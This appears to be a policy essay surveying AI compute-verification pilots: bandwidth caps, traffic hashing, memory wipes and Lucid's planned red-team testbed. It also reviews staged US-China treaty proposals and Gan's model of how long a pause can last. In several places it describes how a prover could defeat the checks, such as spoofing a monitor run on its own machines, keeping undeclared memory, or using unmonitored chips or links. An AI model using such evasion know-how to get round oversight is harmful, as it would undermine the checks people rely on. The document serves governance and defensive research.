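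Image generation came much closer to the cap. The researchers' written protocol gives a range for the cap of 1 to 10 megabits (0.125 to 1.25 megabytes) a second, and a limit at the bottom of that range would have interrupted the image service. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the 1 MB cap, so a working system would need an exception, perhaps with a trusted server to check what the prover was loading.

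The right cap also depends on the size of the cluster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would need about 1.4 MB a second, more than their own cap would have allowed. Training the same model would need roughly 260 GB a second. At 1 MB a second, transmitting its gradients once would take more than two weeks. Negotiators could therefore raise the cap considerably without making ordinary training practical.

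The researchers acknowledge several gaps in the prototype. They call this version "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring program ran on the prover's own machines, where the prover could easily falsify the readings. The program took a reading only every 15 seconds and monitored only the connections that the experiment used. The researchers tested small models on older chips with unusually slow internal links, and did not test the experimental jobs that take up a significant share of real AI computing.

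A more basic worry is that training may change. In reinforcement learning, which AI companies now use heavily, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Most of that computing is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left open whether a cap would stop reinforcement learning, or whether better low-communication methods would eventually work within the cap. A cap also cannot stop training within a single group of chips, or show which model the group is serving. For now, the trial supports the narrower claim that a cap could seriously slow conventional training of large models if someone other than the prover controls the meter.

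### Amodo's hashing and erasure tests

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. Its announcement describes the work as under way and gives no results. Amodo has published tests of two supporting parts, network traffic hashing and memory erasure.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of whether ordinary hardware can hash data as fast as they arrive on a 400-gigabit link, a common speed in AI data centres. Such a link carries up to 50 gigabytes a second, or 595 million packets a second if all are the smallest size. When the engineers fed data to a 32-core server from its own memory, the fastest hashing methods kept up at every packet size. When packets arrived from a real network, no method kept up at 512 bytes or below. All but one kept up at 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum on ordinary networks,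 and all kept up at 9,000 bytes. The result is encouraging because AI data centres use large packets heavily, but a network tap that fell behind on small packets would leave some traffic unrecorded.

The engineers had hoped to use the processor on a network card instead, which would have been smaller and cheaper, but its built-in encryption hardware reached only about 162 gigabits a second. Without that processor, each link would need something like a full server. Amodo Design thinks this is unlikely to be acceptable for schemes covering more than 10,000 links, and expects some schemes to need custom chips. Faster links, at 1,600 gigabits a second, are also coming into use. The engineers have not settled exactly which parts of the traffic to hash. The prover must be able to reproduce those parts perfectly months later, or an honest record will fail the check.

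A prover could store the results of secret work on its chips and continue the work later, so the verifier may want proof that the memory holds nothing undeclared. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a memory-erasure method in which the verifier sends a short seed, and the prover's machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time for each reply. A cheater who had kept something else in memory would have to recalculate the missing numbers within that time.

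If the cheater can compute $r$ hashes a second and has time $t$ to reply, it can manage $q = rt$ of them. The wipe is secure only if

$$q < \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest number of hashes needed to recover any number that the verifier might ask for. The engineers measured 40.9 million hashes a second on their server's main processor and allowed one millisecond, so $q$ was 40,900. They arranged the calculation so that $\gamma$ was 65,536. The margin is not large, and it depends on knowing how fast the prover's processors really are.

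This security takes a lot of computing because the machine has to calculate many more numbers than it finally stores. The job would have taken 61 hours if 130 gibibytes of memory were treated as one block, but dividing the memory into smaller blocks made it much faster. Amodo corrected its first published times after finding that those times did not account for part of the security requirement.

| Erasure task | Time | Basis |
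|---|---|---|
| One 1-terabyte disk | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Working memory of one GB200 tray, a newer Nvidia system | 43 minutes | Scaled up from H200 tests |
| The same system with 15 terabytes of disk | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from the disk test |

The disk could sustain only 160 mebibytes a second, although its maker advertised 4,000 megabytes. If a prover wiped its chips once a day, it would lose about 3 per cent of its working time if the wipe excluded the disks, and all of it if the wipe included them. Amodo Design is considering keeping disks separate from the computing trays or writing to several disks at once. Some memory must also stay intact to run the machine, and the engineers hope to reduce this to less than one gibibyte. They have not yet worked out how to erase the memory in network switches.

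### Lucid's testbed

None of these trials included an independent team trying to defeat the equipment. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial, planned by the start-up Lucid Computing, that would include one. The company will equip two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The equipment will check claims about where the chips are, what jobs they are doing and which model they have loaded. It combines hardware attestation, power sensing and a network card that monitors and restricts traffic.

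The institute will control the red team, the specialists who try to defeat the system, and Lucid will not see their test plan in advance. Before testing begins, the two sides will agree on rules for publishing the results, including failures. This design is better than that of most of the nuclear exercises, because few of them seem to have included anyone told to cheat.

The project is due to last 18 months, and Lucid has set these acceptance targets:

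- The system should estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent, judged against benchmarks for the H100.
- It should detect when somebody moves the chips without permission.
- It should detect network traffic above the approved limits.
- Lucid should fix every vulnerability rated "high" or "critical" that the testers find.

Lucid's account describes plans and contains no results. The targets also don't specify acceptable rates of missed violations or false accusations. The power target would be loose for a large cluster, because an estimate that was consistently 10 per cent too low at a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000. Other measurements might catch the discrepancy, which is one reason for combining them. Still, engineers would probably learn more from a public account of what a competent team managed to defeat than from another successful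 demonstration.

### Outside evaluators

Equipment may be able to show that a cluster ran a particular model, but it can't show what a company plans to train next or whether its staff are worried about those plans. People with access to the company can ask about both. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes developers working with government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute and with outside evaluators including METR, Apollo and SecureBio. But these evaluators often have limited resources and see little of how a company develops its models.

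Companies may let evaluators see more if both sides can protect their secrets. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed audits that would not require the developer to share its model or the auditor to share its tests, which might contain sensitive or even classified information.

Evaluators who work with a company's consent have a weaker claim to stay than the American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory, who were there under a treaty. A foreign government might also doubt the evaluators' reports because the evaluators depend on the company for access.

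Work of this kind can show whether outside evaluators can examine an AI company's models without leaking its secrets, and whether they publish findings that the company dislikes. But to measure how often evaluators would notice a project that managers were determined to hide, a company would have to conceal a few harmless projects as a test and see how many the evaluators found.

### From sixteen chips to a hundred thousand

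The table separates the technical trials that have produced results from those still in progress.

| Trial | Scale | Status | Attempts to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiFR | Three models, on A100 and H200 chips | Results published | A simple one by the researchers, which failed |
| Bandwidth limit | Four A100s | Results published | Basic ones by the researchers, which failed |
| Traffic hashing | One 400-gigabit link | Results published | None reported |
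| Memory erasure | H200 hardware and one disk | Some results measured, others scaled up | None reported |
| Amodo's recomputation pilot | One rack of H200s | Under way | None reported |
| Lucid's testbed | Sixteen H100s | Planned, with no results | Independent team planned |

A cluster of 100,000 chips is 6,250 times the size of Lucid Computing's testbed. The company says that scaling up to that size is an unsolved problem, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices on the network links and making sure each one is installed correctly. If a site needed 10,000 taps and each had a 99.99 per cent chance of being installed correctly, the chance that all of them were correct would be only 37 per cent. A single uncovered link could let the prover bypass the other taps, so inspectors would have to check the wiring as well as the data.

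Lucid also cites Amodo's assessment of the field's progress. Amodo found that the mathematical methods had advanced well, but rated the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and physical security as not on track. Adversarial testing of recomputation had not started. Cankaya's design assumes guards or cameras around the equipment, constant checks on who enters the building and random inspections of the hardware, none of which the completed trials tested.

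Little has changed since August. In a survey dated 1 December, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training now, David expects they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better equipment would let them turn the data centres back on.

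A government could also keep chips in an undeclared building, which would have none of this equipment. Lucid concedes that it cannot verify what happens there. American missile inspectors had the same problem in 1988, when they checked the declared sites in East Germany and missed the SS-23s. Finding undeclared chips would depend on satellites, other intelligence and people willing to report them.

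## Proposals for staged AI verification and how far the nuclear lessons carry over

So far, companies and independent researchers have run the AI trials, and no rival government has taken part. Several groups have proposed ways to get from these trials to methods that the United States and China would both rely on, and the proposals have some support in the industry. According to Amodo Design, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to back tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

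### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials were already planning to talk about AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to a summit in Beijing in May 2026, although only China initially announced them as a formal outcome. The first session took place in September as part of wider trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited the United States that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

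On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods could be useful, but it isn't verification, because a government can learn how to test its own models for dangerous abilities without finding out what its rival is doing. The incident channel is also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the talks and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation,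 and observes that neither includes verification or enforcement.

Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of early December, neither government has announced a joint trial of verification equipment.

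### Where the plans begin

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans, has published the most detailed sequence of steps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those above $10^{22}$. They also sketched six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

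1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, start tracking AI chips and begin research on verification.
2. They open secure channels, give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits, and set up and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
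5. Countries use the time to work out how to develop superintelligence safely.
6. They put those solutions into practice.

American and Chinese officials would therefore test verification on each other only at the third stage. The new incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but the two governments have not announced any exchange of data centre locations. Scher and colleagues also list work that could start today, including pilots that need no host's permission because they use satellite images or public information.

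In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes starting with companies. Each company would regularly report how it divides its computing among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. The auditors would have to confirm both that the computing they can see matches the report and that the company has no undisclosed computing elsewhere. Once this works, a company could prove that it was using no more than, say, 10 per cent of its computing for AI research. Such a cap could apply all the time or only when a risk assessment or capability test showed it was needed.

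Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI needs these reports, unless it switches the chips off, because a company could otherwise break the rules on unmonitored chips. A rule that only delayed training runs would also let software improvements pile up, and progress could jump when the runs resumed. No foreign government would have to take part at first. But China might not trust an auditor the United States accepts, so the two countries would still need some way to check each other's auditors.

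Chinese and Western researchers wrote a third proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026). They discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which presumably mean people with access, mathematical evidence about a computation, and equipment in or around data centres. They also consider how to do verification research that both countries would trust. They say that workable arrangements will need more testing and more discussion with public authorities and companies, and that more capable AI may require more ambitious arrangements. This suggests that advances in AI, more than a fixed timetable, would prompt the next step.

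Panda and McKeon propose an exchange among verification experts. They want AI and nuclear specialists to talk more, because even very good technical work may never lead to a diplomatic agreement or a lasting institution. They recommend preparing now, even though a political opening seems unlikely.

Daley comes closest to describing a programme of joint tests. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers and independent scientists would measure what each system can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. They could begin with unofficial exercises, or with parallel ones in each country, and revise their methods after each short cycle. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise suggests unofficial talks for less sensitive subjects and the government dialogue for the rest, although its focus is on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

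### When to take the next step

Scher and colleagues give no date or required error rate for moving from one stage to the next. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied the reverse problem of when an agreement should relax its limits. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole treaty.

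The most meaningful conditions for relaxing limits are the hardest to verify. Countries might agree to relax a limit once AI safety research has made enough progress, but they could argue indefinitely about whether it has. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may not be safe by then, and companies can spend the preceding months preparing to race. Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits stay in place for a fixed period and a new organisation then specifies the conditions for relaxing them.

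A pilot could provide a clearer trigger than progress in safety research, because the participants can count missed violations and false alarms. For example, two governments could agree in advance that equipment must catch a certain share of staged violations before they start negotiating limits that depend on it. They would still have to agree on which kinds of cheating to stage. That choice largely determines the result, as the fake weapons of 1967 showed.

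### Signals that change

The relationship between an underground explosion and its shock wave depends on physics and geology. Once seismologists had calibrated their formula for a test site, they could use it for years. AI computing also has physical signs. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, argues that advanced AI requires computing power, which makes hardware a promising target for verification. Daley adds that a large training run needs many chips, a lot of electricity and close coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

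The amount of computing used to train a model is much less stably related to the danger it poses. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so a training run that stays under a fixed limit will produce a more capable model each year, as if a 150-kiloton limit allowed a more powerful bomb every year. Models can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer a question. Scher and colleagues therefore propose letting a technical body revise the treaty's definitions and methods, subject to a veto by its governing council.

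The results of an AI pilot may also go out of date quickly. The bandwidth-limit prototype could detect conventional training, for example, but nobody knows whether it would stop reinforcement learning. Engineers would need to repeat such tests as training methods change, which is a good reason for Daley's short cycles.

### Data centres that companies own

In 1988 each government owned the test site and the device that it let the other side measure, but companies own most large AI data centres. Daley points out that governments would make the international commitment, but AI laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers, export-control officials and intelligence agencies would do much of the work, and each has different secrets and incentives.

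Private ownership makes inspection harder, but it did not prevent inspection in nuclear arms control. Soviet inspectors lived outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah for years, and American officials had to persuade private companies to do what the treaty required. Scher and colleagues propose letting owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work, but only in monitored buildings. A willing AI company could also try out verification equipment and invite auditors in without waiting for a treaty, whereas the American and Soviet governments kept close control over who could measure a nuclear explosion.

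### Chips with many lawful uses

START inspectors could count re-entry vehicles under covers because the treaty limited how many each missile carried, regardless of what was inside them. Counting chips shows how much computing power a country has, but not how the country uses it. Daley draws here on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missiles in silos, which are large and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI computing falls between the two because a cluster is a large industrial installation but may serve both customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

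The number of sites adds to the problem. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would cover any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, so Lucid Computing's planned testbed would be just too small to count. If each H100 managed $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a cluster of 16 would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and almost five years to reach the threshold for the ban. Small clusters matter mainly because somebody could combine them. But a rule this strict would probably cover many universities and ordinary businesses, and monitoring them would be far more work than inspecting a few dozen missile bases.

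### How computing growth shortens an agreement

The Group of Scientific Experts spent 20 years preparing for a test-ban treaty, and Daley doubts that AI can wait that long. The missile inspectors of 1988 had only about six months to prepare, but they mostly used tape measures and lists. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how rapid growth in computing would affect a pause even after verification is in place.

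In Gan's example, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The follower then secretly resumes work. The leader has to discover this and respond before the follower catches up.

The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research closes the gap at speed $a$, and copying what the leader has already done closes a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month. In the simplest version of the model, an initial gap of $G_0$ takes

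$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months to close. Copying slows down as the gap shrinks, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. But Gan assumes that each country's computing doubles every six months, which makes the follower's own research, $a$, faster. After 24 months of honest compliance, the gap is exactly as wide as before, but the follower could close it in 5.74 months.

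Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter this. Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of $m$ times a month. The chance of uncovering it within $w$ months is then $1-e^{-mw}$. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the two race openly, as they would if one caught the other in time. Cheating does not pay if

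$$2.5 \;\ge\; 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}),$$

which requires at least a 32 per cent chance of detection in time. Monitoring costs each country $27m$. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so $m$ can be at most 0.056, or one discovery every 18 months on average. The table combines Gan's catch-up times with the best detection rate that this budget would buy.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Best affordable chance of detection in time | Enough to deter cheating? |
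|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 49% | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 43% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 38% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 33% | Just |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 27% | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Gan also calculated how this date would change under other assumptions.

| Change from the main example | Agreement can last until |
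|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Leader needs a month to respond after a discovery | Month 14.8 |
| Computing doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing as the leader | It cannot start |

Gan describes a plan from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause frontier AI from 2035 to 2040. That is more than three times as long as the main example allows.

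The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would consider a race so dangerous that it would not resume work even if it caught the follower cheating. The model also assumes that falling behind temporarily is a disaster in itself, even though in the main example the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first if it resumed work on schedule.

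Other simplifications affect how long the agreement lasts. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it may expose, so a real agreement might be harder to sustain. But computing may grow more slowly than Gan assumes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts slower growth because larger projects take longer and investors are unsure of the returns. If a treaty also froze the number of chips, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling.

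The general argument is still persuasive. Warning time can fall rapidly even when the capability gap looks stable, so monitoring that is adequate in the first month of a pause may not be by the twentieth. Deterrence is also a modest standard, since a country that cheats with a 32 per cent chance of detection would still succeed about two times in three.

Speed also affects withdrawal rules. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would give up or disable its large clusters. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up. The longer notice protects members from one another, so negotiators would have to decide whether that danger was greater than the one from outsiders.

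### The case for joint pilots now

Gan's results are one of the better reasons to start pilots early. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement by about a year, while each month the leader needs to respond shortens it by about four months. Pilots run before a pause could reduce both the cost and the delay, at a stage when mistakes would do little harm. They should therefore measure how much the equipment costs and how long it takes to investigate an alarm, as well as how often alarms are right.

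A political opening may also be brief. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for when leaders decide to act. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that research now can reduce the costs and security worries that would otherwise prevent an agreement. One scheme in the report would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate, jointly verified data centre where both sides could run checks without exposing private data. A small version of this shared data centre would suit a joint pilot. Engineers from both countries could inspect it from the start and run only openly available models on it, so neither side would have much to hide.

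Supporters often cite nuclear precedents. Amodo Design, which builds AI verification equipment and so has an interest in the outcome, mentions Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) also credit the Joint Verification Experiment with helping arms control progress. But neither project was a joint pilot held before negotiations. Vela was an American research programme, and the 1988 experiment came after the two governments had agreed to resume formal talks. The private seismic stations of 1986 are a closer match for the unofficial exercises that Daley suggests.

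### Secrets and false assurance

A pilot inside a working data centre could reveal a lot to the other side. Daley warns that even summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns in chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. The other side could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. A country that fears this will release less, which will make its rival less sure that the country is complying and lead the rival to demand more access.

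Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* offers a partial answer. It argues that leading companies in both countries probably know the industry's general technical statistics already, so publishing them would be unlikely to change who is ahead. This is a reasonable defence of company reports, but not of attaching an instrument to a rival's network cables. For such instruments, Daley wants engineers to measure how much a system reveals after repeated questions and in combination with other data, and to let the host check what inspectors have kept. Researchers have reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their method would work against a government. The safest course is to begin with artificial workloads, much as British and Norwegian teams used cobalt in place of plutonium.

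Artificial workloads and cooperative hosts increase the other risk, false assurance. A method might work perfectly on 16 chips when nobody is trying to defeat it, and politicians might then cite the result as proof that a treaty was safe. Daley suggests agreeing in advance on the kinds of cheating to test, disclosing who paid for the work, having an independent team repeat it, and publishing the range of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trusted could receive the results of sensitive tests, keep the methods secret and release the conclusions.

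Publishing failures carries a political risk. Daley expects opponents of AI limits to exploit technical uncertainty, as opponents of a test ban did. Opponents can keep demanding more tests by thinking of new ways someone might cheat. If governments decided beforehand what error rate they would accept, opponents would at least find it harder to raise the standard each time engineers met it.

### Technology or politics?

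Center for Humane Technology's *We need AI treaties* argues that nuclear agreements happened "largely because of technology", since rivals could not trust each other's promises until they could check them. Panda and McKeon accept that technology was a limit, but expect politics to be the main obstacle for AI, as it was for nuclear weapons.

The nuclear record supports Panda and McKeon's view more than the technological account. In 2002 the Trilateral Initiative's experts reported no technical barrier to inspections, but the inspections never began. Current events also fit their view, because they reflect political positions that a better network tap would not have changed. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for coordination on safety. *Warm embrace, fragile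 truce* (CNA, 2026) reports that analysts thought new American limits on chip exports would test the improvement in relations.

This is an argument against expecting pilots to produce an agreement, but not against running them. Panda and McKeon themselves recommend technical preparation. Politicians who want an agreement still need a way to check it, and political opponents of one can point to technical problems until those problems are solved.

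### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Panda has also written, with Chris LaRoche, about the problems with comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Panda and McKeon object, among other things, that AI writers don't distinguish the IAEA's inspections of civilian nuclear plants from arms control between rivals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), for example, compares the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents one by one. This is a sensible way to borrow from the IAEA, because a seal or an inspection procedure may be useful even if the two technologies have little else in common. But the comparison cannot establish that a method designed for civilian plants would satisfy a military rival.

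Scher and colleagues deliberately mix the two models. An international body would collect declarations and inspection reports, as the IAEA does, but would pass everything to the United States and China, and each would judge compliance for itself. The surprise inspections come from the chemical weapons treaty. Inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. However, the governing council would have to approve each visit by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Unless the final rules prevented it, either could block an inspection of its own territory.

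Daley raises the deeper objection that the analogy holds for methods but not for strategy. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, so neither expected to win by getting slightly ahead. A country that leads in AI might hope for a lasting monopoly, and would then have little reason to give its rival early warning. Scher and colleagues would reply that superintelligence built with current methods would endanger the winner too. If both governments believed that, they would have much the same reason for restraint as the nuclear powers did. But Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins" about the competition with China.
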